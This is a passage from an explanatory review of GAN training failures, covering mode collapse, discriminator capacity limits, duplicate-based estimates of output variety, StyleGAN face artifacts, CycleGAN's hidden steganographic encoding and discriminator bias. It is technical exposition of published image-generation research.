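A preference for one output can also spread through the generator's weights, because every image depends on the same weights. Thanh-Tung and colleagues analysed a layer in which one set of weights already produces something close to a real example. An update that pulls a mixed output towards that example makes the other weights more similar to the first set, so later outputs vary less. The weight matrix loses rank, meaning that its outputs can vary in fewer independent directions. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) explains more generally how a preference spreads from some random inputs to many others, but says that the onset of collapse still needs explaining.

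Models without a discriminator can lose modes too, so missing modes alone do not show that a generator exploited its discriminator. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) describes something akin to mode collapse in a simple diffusion model. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) found two ways it can happen in flow models. They trained a linear model to minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages only over the model's own outputs. Some runs settled permanently on solutions with missing modes, although the model could represent all of them, and these solutions had weights of lower effective rank. They found no such permanent trap with flow matching, which trains on real examples. But the model learned the modes one after another and took longer to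 learn the smaller ones, so training could end before it reached them.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

In the ideal theory, a generator reaches the lowest loss only by reproducing the whole distribution of real images. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that this fails for a discriminator with a limited number of weights, p. They define the distance between two distributions, μ and ν, by how well the best discriminator of that size can separate them:

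d(μ, ν) = max_D { E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))] } − 2φ(1/2)

E_μ and E_ν are averages over the distributions μ and ν. The function φ replaces the logarithm used in the 2014 objective. The last term makes the distance zero when no discriminator can do better than outputting 0.5 everywhere.

Now let μ be the distribution of real images. Draw m images from it, and let μ̂ be the output of a generator that produces only those m images, each equally often. The theorem states that if

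m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p / ε) / ε²

then d(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Here c is a constant, Δ bounds the size of φ, L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and L_φ limits how fast φ changes with that output. In words, a generator with a repertoire of roughly p/ε² images, ignoring the logarithm and constants, can come within ε of a perfect result against every discriminator of that size.

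The proof starts with a single discriminator chosen in advance. Its average score over m random real images is probably close to its average over all real images, and the chance of a gap larger than ε shrinks exponentially as m grows. A network with p weights can represent only a limited number of substantially different scoring functions. That number grows exponentially with p, so an m somewhat larger than p/ε² keeps the gap small for all of them at once. More training photographs would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

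The set of images the generator produces can still be very large. For a million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, about 500 times as many as CelebA contains. The theorem proves that a generator with limited variety can satisfy the discriminator, but it does not show that training will find such a generator or that large discriminators permit severe collapse.

Much simpler discriminators permit complete collapse. In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) analyse a discriminator whose score is quadratic, so its average depends only on the average squares and products of the data. Suppose the data are single numbers, half of them +1 and half −1. Their average square is 1, the same as for a generator that always outputs +1, so a quadratic score cannot separate the two. Bond and Doğan note that discriminators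 with higher-order terms generally can separate such distributions.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of generated faces to count the different ones. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from how soon duplicates appear. The method uses the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday exceeds 50 per cent, although there are 365 possible days. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the probability of at least one duplicate among M images is approximately

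1 − e^(−M²/2N)

A generator almost never repeats an image pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They generated a batch of faces, had a program pick out the 20 pairs closest in pixel distance, and judged by eye whether any pair showed the same face.

For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. With a probability of 0.5 and a batch size of M = 400, the estimated number of different faces the generator can produce is N = 400² / (2 × 0.693), or about 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the simpler rule N ≈ M² and concluded that there were fewer than 160,000, less than the number of training photographs. For ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to random inputs, duplicates became likely only in batches of about 1,000, which implies up to a million different faces. The duplicated faces differed from their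 nearest training photographs, so the generators had not simply memorised the dataset.

The estimate depends on all outputs being about equally likely. If a generator made one particular face 10 per cent of the time and never repeated any other, about 61 per cent of batches of 20 faces would contain a duplicate. Favouring one face so heavily is a fault, and the test can detect it, but the test does not always show how many other faces the generator can make.

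On CIFAR-10, a GAN trained with class labels repeated itself within 500 images of aeroplanes or ships, but within only 50 images of cars or frogs. The M² rule suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 different images of cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

Arora and Zhang also tested whether variety depends on the size of the discriminator, as the theorem suggests. They trained DCGANs with eight discriminator sizes and kept the other settings the same. The estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but the stacked-digit experiment is consistent with it. Without unrolling, doubling the width of the discriminator's layers raised the number of combinations from 31 to 628.

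### Objects missing from generated scenes

Counting duplicates does not reveal what a generator leaves out. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for these omissions with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image with one of 336 object classes. They compared the area covered by each class in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs. ProGAN's images of churches had too few people, cars and fences, and its images of bedrooms lacked people, cushions, carpets and lamps, among other things.

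They summarised the differences in a single score, computed like FID but from object areas. Lower scores are better. On bedrooms, an earlier model called WGAN-GP scored 428.4, ProGAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. StyleGAN matched the amounts of bed, curtain and cushion well but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

The count could also be low because the generator drew people so badly that the segmentation network did not recognise them. Bau and colleagues therefore took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest images that the later layers of the generator could produce. The reconstructions showed the scene with no person in it, rather than with a distorted one.

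The 2014 formula suggests why the generator is penalized so little for leaving people out. Suppose that a fifth of real church photographs include a person, and that the generator draws only empty churches but otherwise matches the photographs perfectly. The optimal discriminator gives each of its images 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 0.44, only slightly below the 0.5 of a perfect match. A church with a malformed figure that never occurs in real photographs would score close to zero. A generator that cannot yet draw people well is therefore penalized much more for trying to draw them than for omitting them, even though a church with a well-drawn person would score close to 1. A discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot give an empty church a very low score, since many real churches are empty. Some later designs let the discriminator examine several images together.

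### Is a collapsed generator unrealistic?

Each image from a collapsed generator may be realistic on its own. The repertoire in the theorem, for example, consists of real photographs. Researchers therefore often measure precision, the share of generated examples that resemble real data, separately from recall, the share of the real data that the generator can reproduce. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) trained a standard GAN on two-dimensional clusters and measured a precision of 0.992 and a recall of only 0.184, which means that almost every generated point was plausible but the generator missed most of the data.

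Collapse can even make individual images look better. Metz and colleagues observe that a generator with fewer modes can concentrate on typical examples and devote more capacity to each. When they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of unrolling steps, the samples showed no obvious difference in quality. But when they searched each generator for its closest match to particular training photographs, the generator with ten unrolling steps had the best match for 61 per cent of the photographs, and the standard one for less than 1 per cent.

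Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Goodfellow noted that a GAN can still be useful for drawing a picture to match a caption, where a few acceptable answers may be enough. But a collapsed generator fails as a model of the real distribution, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls the problem "the central concern with adversarial training". Lin and colleagues found that even generators that reach every mode can produce too little variety within each. On points arranged in a ring, a GAN with a gradient penalty had a recall of 0.948, but its points were so bunched that they lay close to only 37 per cent of the real ones. Huang and colleagues' model, built around the relativistic loss, had the same problem on artificial data.

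Sometimes the repeated output is itself unrealistic. One developer reported on a programming forum that a generator had started producing completely blue images, which were useless as a collection, and that training made no further progress. The developer guessed that the images fooled the discriminator because they could pass for photographs of the sky. Arora and Zhang documented a clearer case when they applied their duplicate test to bedrooms generated by a DCGAN. The closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

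## What mistakes did adversarially trained generators make in faces and other images?

Anyone could see that the corrupted bedrooms were failures. As GANs improved, their typical errors became smaller, from animals with the wrong number of body parts in 2016 to misshapen pupils and hair that stays still while the head moves in 2021. Most people who described these errors also proposed a cause, but few named the discriminator, and the best-documented errors were traced to particular parts of the generator.

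### Counting, perspective and body plans

Mode collapse was at first the most obvious fault of GANs trained on ImageNet. Researchers then let the discriminator compare each image with a batch of others to detect repetition. Goodfellow reports that this reduced collapse enough for other faults to stand out. At 128 by 128 pixels, animals often had the wrong number of body parts, and objects looked too flat or lined up too neatly with the edges of the image. One animal, which Goodfellow names "Fallout Cow", had the build of both a four-legged and a two-legged animal. He expected better network architectures to solve many of these problems.

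Counting errors are hard to interpret in photographs of animals because one leg may hide another, so a picture of a cat with three visible legs is not necessarily wrong. Rege and Monteleoni (2019), in *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs*, removed this ambiguity by drawing their own dataset. Each of its 5,000 images measured 28 by 28 pixels and contained exactly three squares, which never overlapped and varied only in position.

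Two GANs, one modelled on DCGAN and one with a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty, were trained on images of three squares but generated anywhere from zero to five, after as many as 150,000 training steps. The squares were always upright, however, and when the training images contained a single square, most generated images did too. Starting the three-square training from a network that could already generate one square did not noticeably improve the results.

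No training image contained four squares, so an ideal discriminator would have scored such an image at zero. Rege and Monteleoni did not test whether their discriminators could tell three squares from four, so either network could be at fault. Their experiments on simpler data suggest how the generator might cause the error. A generator is a continuous function, so a small change in its random input changes its output only slightly. If the real data form separate clusters, a continuous generator must place some points in the gaps between them, and theirs did. Similarly, if one random input puts a square on the left and another puts it on the right, an input halfway between them might produce both squares or neither. Rege and Monteleoni do not make this connection, and they leave open whether GANs can learn such a rule at all.

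### Faces whose two sides do not match

Faces are easier to generate than ImageNet's images because they share one layout and the training photographs usually show them from the front. ProGAN's faces were convincing at first glance, but their left and right halves often didn't match. Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019), in *Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations*, noticed that many generated faces had eyes of clearly different colours, which is rare in real people. Their program finds the two irises, averages the colour of each and measures how far the averages differ in hue, saturation and brightness.

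Matern and colleagues suggest that the random numbers used to generate a new face may not correspond to a meaningful combination of features. The resulting image mixes several faces harmoniously but lacks consistency as a whole. Blends between two given faces, however, usually looked plausible.

Some faces generated by ProGAN had eyes of different colours, but so did some from Glow, a flow model that trains without a discriminator. The mismatch therefore does not show that a generator exploited its discriminator, although ProGAN's discriminator may have failed to correct it.

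In *Telling the Difference Between Real and AI-Generated Faces Is Getting Harder*, the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald (2018) points out that paired earrings usually match in the training photographs but not in the generated ones. Generated people could also be cross-eyed or have ears at different heights. He attributes this to the difficulty of managing "long-distance dependencies", meaning relations between distant parts of an image. The explanation fits convolutional networks, whose small filters mean that information about one ear must pass through many layers before it can affect the other.

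StyleGAN still had the problem. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a 2019 online guide to StyleGAN images from Which Face Is Real?, shows glasses with a different frame on each side, half a moustache, and a shirt with two kinds of collar. Some mouths have three incisors, strands of hair float free of the head, and bright colours bleed from the background onto the skin.

Backgrounds had more severe errors than faces. Some looked like a torn photograph or a cubist painting, and a second person at the edge of the picture could be grotesque. Faces in the training set resemble one another closely, but the streets, furniture and companions around them vary, so the networks have few examples of each kind of background to learn from. This probably matters more than the reason given by Which Face Is Real?, that the network trains on the face and focuses less on the sides. That reason can't be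 the full explanation, because the discriminator receives the background pixels too.

### Reflections and pupils

StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, largely eliminated lopsided faces and mismatched eye colours, although none of its changes concerned anatomy. Finer mismatches remained, including in the reflections on the cornea, the transparent front of the eye. In a typical portrait, both eyes face the same distant lamps or windows, so the bright spots on the two corneas have nearly the same shape.

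Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, tested whether the bright spots in the two eyes match in photographs from FFHQ and faces from StyleGAN2. Their program isolates the spots in each eye, overlays the two sets, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and spots that do not overlap score 0. The photographs scored clearly higher than the generated faces, in which the spots could differ between the eyes in number, shape or position. Real photographs also show a mismatch when a lamp is close to the face or visible to only one eye.

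Generated faces also had pupils with ragged outlines. A real pupil looks like a circle, or like an ellipse when the head turns. In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) fitted an ellipse to the pupils in 1,600 photographs and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces, then measured how closely the outline followed the ellipse within four pixels of the edge. A randomly chosen photograph had more regular pupils than a randomly chosen generated face 91 per cent of the time (an area under the curve of 0.91). The sample included only images in which the software could find the pupils, and some eye diseases also make real pupils irregular. Guo and colleagues saw the same defect in images from ProGAN and StyleGAN3 and in the eyes of generated animals.

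For the mismatched reflections, Hu and colleagues blame the models' "lack of understanding of human face anatomy", and Guo and colleagues blame missing physiological constraints for the errors in the pupils. These explanations mostly restate the errors. GAN training includes no rule about anatomy, but the training photographs are full of round pupils and matching reflections, and an ideal discriminator would give a low score to a face without them. The same kind of training made StyleGAN2's eye colours match, and neither explanation accounts for why the feedback corrected the colour of the iris but not the outline of the pupil. Size may be part of the reason, since errors in a pupil's outline affect only a few pixels in an image of about a million, but neither group tested this.

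### Blobs shaped like water droplets

Most StyleGAN images contained a shiny blob resembling a water droplet, often where the hair met the background. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blob inside the network even when the finished image did not show it. It first appeared in the layers that work at 64 by 64 pixels and grew stronger in every later layer. They call the blob puzzling because the discriminator "should be able to detect it".

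They traced the droplet to normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range. Normalization had already caused faults in GANs. Goodfellow's tutorial shows two batches of sixteen generated images, one tinted orange and the other green, because the network had rescaled each image using statistics from its whole batch. StyleGAN instead rescaled each feature map separately. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some feature is present at each position in the image. Giving every map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the style is applied erases any information carried by one map being stronger than another.

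A spike in the map gets around this. Normalization leaves a map of 64 by 64, or 4,096, numbers unchanged if their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If the generator raises one of those numbers to 640, the standard deviation of the whole map rises to about 10. Normalization then divides everything by about 10, so the rest of the map becomes a tenth as strong. By adjusting the height of the spike, the generator can set the strength of everything else. Karras and colleagues propose that the droplet is this spike. As evidence, they report that the droplets disappeared completely when they removed the normalization step.

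Removing it also took away StyleGAN's ability to control coarse and fine features separately, so StyleGAN2 rescales the weights of each layer instead:

w″ = w′ / √(Σ w′² + ε)

Here w′ is a weight after the style has scaled it, the sum runs over all the weights that feed one feature map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor estimates the map's likely strength from these weights, without using the values in the map. A spike in those values therefore doesn't affect the scaling, and the droplets disappeared.

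In roughly one StyleGAN image in a thousand, the droplet failed to form, and the image was severely corrupted because the facial features came through too strongly for the later layers to handle. This suggests why feedback from the discriminator might not have removed the droplet even if the discriminator detected it. The generator had come to depend on the spike, so a small update that weakened it would have damaged the face.

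A later study, *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021), explains the blobs somewhat differently, saying that StyleGAN's architecture makes certain values grow from layer to layer. It too holds that the effect of normalization compounds through the network. Neither ProGAN nor the style-transfer method from which StyleGAN borrowed the normalization step produced the blobs by itself. Both explanations place the cause in the generator.

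Removing the droplets barely changed the FID on FFHQ, which went from 4.40 to 4.39, even though people had used the droplets as a reliable sign of a generated face.

### Teeth and hair that stay in place

Some errors appear only across a series of related images. Gradually changing the generator's random input can make the head in the image turn. In such sequences from StyleGAN, the teeth sometimes stayed aligned with the camera instead of turning with the head. Eyes and teeth could stay in place and then jump to a new position.

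Karras and colleagues argued in the StyleGAN2 paper that progressive growing, ProGAN's method of adding layers during training, ties features to particular positions in the image. Each resolution serves for a while as the final output, so its layers learn to produce the sharpest detail they can. The finished network then has too much fine detail in its middle layers, which holds the features in place. StyleGAN2 trains all its layers from the start. This change, together with new architectures for the generator and discriminator, lowered the FID on FFHQ from 4.34 to 3.31.

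The same investigation showed that the generator was not using its full resolution. Its images looked like sharpened 512-pixel pictures, without the finest detail of real 1,024-pixel photographs. The likely cause was a lack of capacity, and doubling the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers of both networks lowered FID further, to 2.84.

StyleGAN2 still had a related fault, called texture sticking. When a head moved, the texture of its hair, fur or skin stayed at the same pixels. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) showed this by averaging many images of an animal generated from slightly different random inputs. Details that move with the animal should blur in the average, but StyleGAN2's fur stayed sharp.

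"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" traced this fault to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid is too coarse for the detail it carries, such as the shimmering stripes on a finely striped shirt on television. Generators enlarge an image step by step. The crudest way to enlarge a 4-by-4 grid to 8 by 8 is to copy each value into a block of four, but the edges of the blocks then mark which positions are odd and which are even. When this happens at every scale, later layers can use the marks to locate each pixel exactly. Smoother enlargement methods leave fainter traces, but training can amplify even those. The generator can then tie texture to fixed positions in the image instead of to the face.

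StyleGAN3 suppresses the traces with much stronger filters. To measure the effect, Karras and colleagues shifted the generator's internal input and compared the resulting image with one made by shifting the finished picture. The two are identical if texture moves correctly. On a version of FFHQ with unaligned faces, the average squared difference between them was about 38,000 times smaller for StyleGAN3 than for StyleGAN2. FID again changed little, from 3.79 to 3.67, and on the ordinary aligned version it rose slightly, from 2.70 to 2.79.

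Both models used the same discriminator, so the repair did not depend on better feedback. The feedback could not easily have prevented the error, because these discriminators score still images separately, and a still image with sticking texture may look perfectly real. The generator was therefore not trained to make texture move correctly.

In StyleGAN3's aligned faces, teeth still did not move correctly when the head turned, although the model no longer used progressive growing and its filters had fixed the hair. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator was "accidentally preferring to see the front teeth at certain pixel locations". Developers rarely name a false preference as the likely cause of a specific defect in their model. They did not test this explanation, and the preference might partly reflect the data, because FFHQ's faces are aligned and front teeth may really occur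 more often at some pixels than at others.

StyleGAN3's generator also introduced new artifacts. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands across the skin in nearly all of StyleGAN3's selected sample images, and shows one face with no eyelashes and near-hexagonal patterns in the glasses. StyleGAN2's images did not have the bands. This evidence comes from visual inspection, but the patterns resemble those Karras and colleagues had shown inside the network, which again suggests that the generator is the source. Fainter regularities, detectable only through frequency analysis, are relevant to how much the discriminator contributes.

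### The map that contained a photograph

CycleGAN, an adversarially trained system from 2017, produced images that looked right but had an invisible fault. It converts images from one collection into the style of another without needing matched pairs. For example, it can turn aerial photographs into street maps, or the reverse. One network, M, makes the maps, and another, P, makes the photographs. Each has its own discriminator, which judges whether its images look real.

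That alone would allow M to produce a realistic map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore adds a reconstruction loss, which requires each image to survive a round trip:

‖P(M(x)) − x‖ + ‖M(P(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars denote the difference between two images. The first term is small if P can recover the original photograph from M's map. The designers hoped this term would make the map show what was in the photograph, with roads and buildings where the photograph had them.

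Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that photographs converted to maps and back kept details that were not visible in the maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in its place. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result.

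A map leaves out the colour of roofs and the positions of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and nobody could tell from its visible content which one is right. The reconstruction loss still penalized every missing detail. The generator M lowered this loss by storing the details in the map as a pattern too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast, the pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank. It did not appear in a real map treated the same way.

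They then disturbed the maps to find out where the information was.

- Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is imperceptible, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, although it altered the part of the map that people can see.

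Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine-grained pattern rather than the visible map. The pattern also behaved like a code. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in two places, one at a time, and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made P generate both trees. Adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

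P was so sensitive that Chu and colleagues could make it output an aerial photograph of their choice by calculating a faint alteration to almost any map. The altered map is an adversarial example, like those Arjovsky and Bottou predicted for generators trained against noisy discriminators. As CycleGAN trained, smaller alterations were enough. Chu and colleagues conclude that the two networks were in effect cooperating. M learned to write the faint signal and P learned to react to it, since both lowered the same loss.

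The case complicates the contrast between direct and indirect feedback because the reconstruction loss compares P's output with the real photograph pixel by pixel. The shortcut arose despite this comparison because the loss measured whether P could recover the photograph, while the designers wanted a map with meaningful visible content. Since a second trainable network stood between the map and the comparison, the two networks could develop a private code.

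The map discriminator did not prevent this, although in principle it could have, since real maps lacked the pattern. Chu and colleagues did not examine whether the discriminator failed to detect the pattern or detected it but was outweighed by the reconstruction loss. They suggest giving the map an extra channel, separate from its colours, to hold the leftover information. They also warn that any system that trains one network through another, including ordinary GANs, may be open to similar shortcuts.

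### Fooling people and matching the data

People do poorly at spotting good synthetic faces. In an experiment in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, participants averaged 48.2 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. With training and feedback after every answer, the average was 59.0 per cent. The article recommends looking for the old clues, such as mismatched earrings and spectacle frames. It also notes that people mostly look back and forth between a face's eyes and mouth, which may be why they overlook errors elsewhere.

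The pupil test did much better with a single measurement. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for photographs and generated faces, an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83 per cent. The two figures come from different sets of images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a generated face can evidently fool a human viewer while differing from photographs in a way a simple program can measure.

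GAN training aims to match the data, which is different from fooling people. Suppose 1 in 200 real people and 1 in 10 generated faces have eyes of different colours. Any one of those generated faces could belong to a real person, but the optimal discriminator from the 2014 theory would score them at 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.1), or about 0.05, because they are twenty times too common. A generator that never drew such eyes might fool people more often, but it would leave out the real people who have them.

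Real images can also look fake to people. Goodfellow included one real photograph among his examples of flattened perspective and challenged readers to find it. A generator that matched the data exactly would sometimes produce a picture like that one, and viewers might reject it.

The generated faces also match only the training data. StyleGAN's faces mostly look straight at the camera and are shown from the neck up against a plain background. Hu and colleagues suggest that the portrait pose comes from the training photographs. If so, the generator has reproduced its data correctly, but a group of its faces would still stand out among the holiday and office photographs that people use as profile pictures.

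## How much of the blame lies with the discriminator?

An artifact can survive training because the discriminator does not respond to it, because the generator cannot avoid producing it, or because training stops before the two networks converge. More than one of these explanations can apply, since a flaw in the generator's design may create an artifact that weak feedback then fails to remove. The repairs to StyleGAN showed that several visible defects came from the generator, but they did not establish how well the discriminator evaluated images. Researchers have since tested trained discriminators on new images, added other sources of feedback to the training, and trained each network without the other.

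### What trained discriminators score as real

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* and tested its discriminator on ImageNet photographs. It classified more than 98 per cent of its training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55 per cent of those it had not trained on. They concluded that the discriminator memorises its training set instead of learning a meaningful boundary between real and generated images.

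The training photographs and the new ones are all real. A discriminator that had learned what photographs look like would accept nearly all the new ones, while one that accepted only its training photographs would reject nearly all of them. BigGAN's discriminator did neither. In an online discussion titled *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, one participant suggested that the network "acts nonsensically" on images it wasn't trained on. That would fit the theory, which does not determine the discriminator's score away from the training examples.

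Memorisation does not necessarily spoil the generator's images. BigGAN's outputs visibly differed from the nearest training photographs, so the generator had not simply copied what the discriminator had memorised. Brock and colleagues tried to reduce memorisation with a smaller discriminator or with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but the results got worse. They argue that the discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise to new photographs. How it classifies those photographs is therefore weak evidence about its gradient at generated images, the only feedback the generator uses.

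A more direct check is whether the discriminator gives lower scores to worse generated images. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* reports that ProGAN's scores for normal and defective images overlap, which shows that the discriminator often does not. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues sorted the images by hand and labelled 38.7 per cent of the faces, 16.8 per cent of the churches and 40.9 per cent of the bedrooms as defective. These rates depend on their criteria, which must have been stricter than a first glance. Faces with more severe defects did not reliably score lower, and two faces with similar background faults received different scores.

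Training may produce some of this overlap. If the discriminator consistently gives a defect a low score, the generator's updates tend to remove it. The remaining defects are then likely to be ones that barely affect the score, or that the generator cannot remove without lowering the score in some other way.

### Brightness, colour and hair

A discriminator may also favour features that have nothing to do with realism. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, scored the face photographs in FFHQ with the discriminator of a StyleGAN3 model that had trained on them. They compared the scores with each photograph's relative luminance, a measure of brightness:

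Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose roughly linearly with Y. It also rose with redness, and many of the highest-scoring photographs showed pink hair, although it is uncommon in the dataset. Human raters identified 74 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black. Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring faces.

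The researchers then collected 1,043 new photographs through an image search, cropped them to the face, and had online participants label perceived race and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered men's scores, and Black men with long hair scored lowest of all. Hair length made no substantial difference for white and Asian women, but Black women scored lower with long hair.

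Grissom and colleagues call the preference for red pathological because the colours with the highest scores are rare in the training data. But the ideal score reflects how common a feature is among real images relative to generated ones, so the high scores could mean that the generator produced faces with those colours even more rarely. Earlier research that Grissom and colleagues cite found that StyleGAN2 most often generates white women, which would fit this reading, since the highest scores went to men.

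The study used only real faces, and the same measurements on generated faces would be needed to tell whether the discriminator has a false preference or is responding correctly to the generator's output. The study also examined only one trained model. It does show that the discriminator's score is not a neutral measure of how real a face looks, and that anyone who used it to select images would favour some groups of people over others.

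### Differences that recur in every generator

Researchers can find out what discriminators leave uncorrected by training a new classifier on images from a finished generator. Pathak and Dufour did this over five rounds in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*. In round 0, they trained StyleGAN2 models independently on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels and froze the generators. They then trained classifiers on photographs and on images from 15 of the generators, and tested the classifiers on images from 10 others.

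In each later round they trained new GANs from scratch with an extra term in the generator's loss:

L = −[log D(G(z)) + φ Σ_j log C_j(G(z))]

D is the ordinary discriminator, which trains alongside the generator. Each C_j is a classifier from an earlier round with frozen weights, and φ scales the classifiers' contribution. With StyleGAN2, φ was only 0.001. New classifiers then trained on the new generators' images, and the cycle repeated. The table gives the share of generated images that classifiers detected, always pairing generators with classifiers they had not been trained with.

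| Round | Detected by classifiers from the same round | Detected by classifiers from the round before | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | – | 36.98 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 2.8% | 36.62 |
| 2 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 36.67 |
| 3 | 93.1% | 1.4% | 36.39 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 1.8% | 36.83 |

The 99.3 per cent in round 0 means that generators with different starting weights and different discriminators produced many of the same artifacts. Chance events in a single training run would not explain such agreement.

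The artifacts were also avoidable. Giving the classifiers a very small weight stopped new generators from producing the artifacts that the old classifiers detected, with no visible loss of quality and almost no change in FID. Pathak and Dufour could also remove the artifacts from a finished round 0 generator by training it a little further with the extra term. The generator could evidently produce images without these artifacts but had lacked the feedback to remove them.

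But the new generators had other artifacts, which they again shared. Detection within the same round fell to 85.8 per cent by round 4, which may mean that the generators were starting to differ more. When each new generator had to fool only the classifier from the round before, the old artifacts came back, and classifiers from two rounds earlier could detect them. This resembles the generator that circled between clusters because its discriminator had stopped rejecting outputs it was no longer given.

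The original discriminators may still have been capable of detecting the artifacts. A classifier can train to completion, as could the new discriminators that Arjovsky and Bottou trained against frozen generators. An ordinary discriminator has to keep up with a generator that changes after every step, so it may not have learned to detect the artifacts yet.

### Fooling a judge that has stopped learning

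The classifiers in these experiments are fixed, so they do not adapt as the generator is trained to evade them. In round 1, their detection rate fell from 99.3 to 2.8 per cent, but new classifiers detected the images as easily as before. The generators had exploited the fixed classifiers, raising their score without making the images harder to tell from photographs, although this did not make the faces look worse.

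The new classifiers were just as narrow. Those from rounds 1 to 4 detected fewer than 1 per cent of the images from round 0, even though those images still contained their original artifacts. A classifier that detects nearly every image from one group of generators has learned that group's flaws rather than what photographs look like.

The classifier's architecture also affected what a generator learned. Pathak and Dufour compared three common types of image classifier. Each figure below is the average share of generated images that a classifier detected when the generator had trained against a different one.

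| Classifier used for the test | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

Images that fooled one ResNet-50 also fooled others, but Inception-v3 classifiers still caught about half of them. MobileNetV2 classifiers, which have about a tenth as many weights as either of the others, differed even among themselves. Two of ten responded to different artifacts from most of the rest, and a generator trained against either of the two fooled almost none of six others. Pathak and Dufour suspect that a small classifier learns only some of the available artifacts. Generators therefore exploited weaknesses shared by a whole family of networks, or by a few small ones, more than quirks specific to one set of weights.

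A smaller experiment, with DCGANs trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, gave a different result. As Pathak and Dufour raised the weight on the fixed classifier, the generator learned to fool it but not other classifiers trained in the same way. The generator's output also collapsed, from varied digits at low weights to nothing but strokes resembling a 1 once the classifier had as much weight as the discriminator.

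The two experiments differed in data, architecture and the weight on the classifier as well as in generator size, so they don't show that size is what let the larger generator score well with a fixed classifier without losing image quality. In the StyleGAN2 runs, the classifier's term had a thousandth of the discriminator's weight, so a discriminator that was still being updated dominated the training and could penalise any loss of quality.

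Brock and colleagues took a BigGAN that was training well, froze its discriminator and continued to train the generator. The images deteriorated immediately. The discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, climbed above 300. Its scores for real photographs could not change because its weights were fixed, so the increase came entirely from generated images that it scored as extremely real. The generator had found scoring errors that further training of the discriminator would normally have corrected.

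### Training without a resting point

The same experiment showed that BigGAN had not reached equilibrium, the point at which neither network can improve its own loss by changing alone. The generator could greatly improve its score when the discriminator was frozen. When the generator was frozen instead, the discriminator's loss fell slowly towards zero, so it could still get better at telling real images from generated ones.

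Each BigGAN training run on ImageNet eventually broke down unless Brock and colleagues heavily restricted the discriminator. When a run broke down, image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. The researchers used the generator from before the breakdown.

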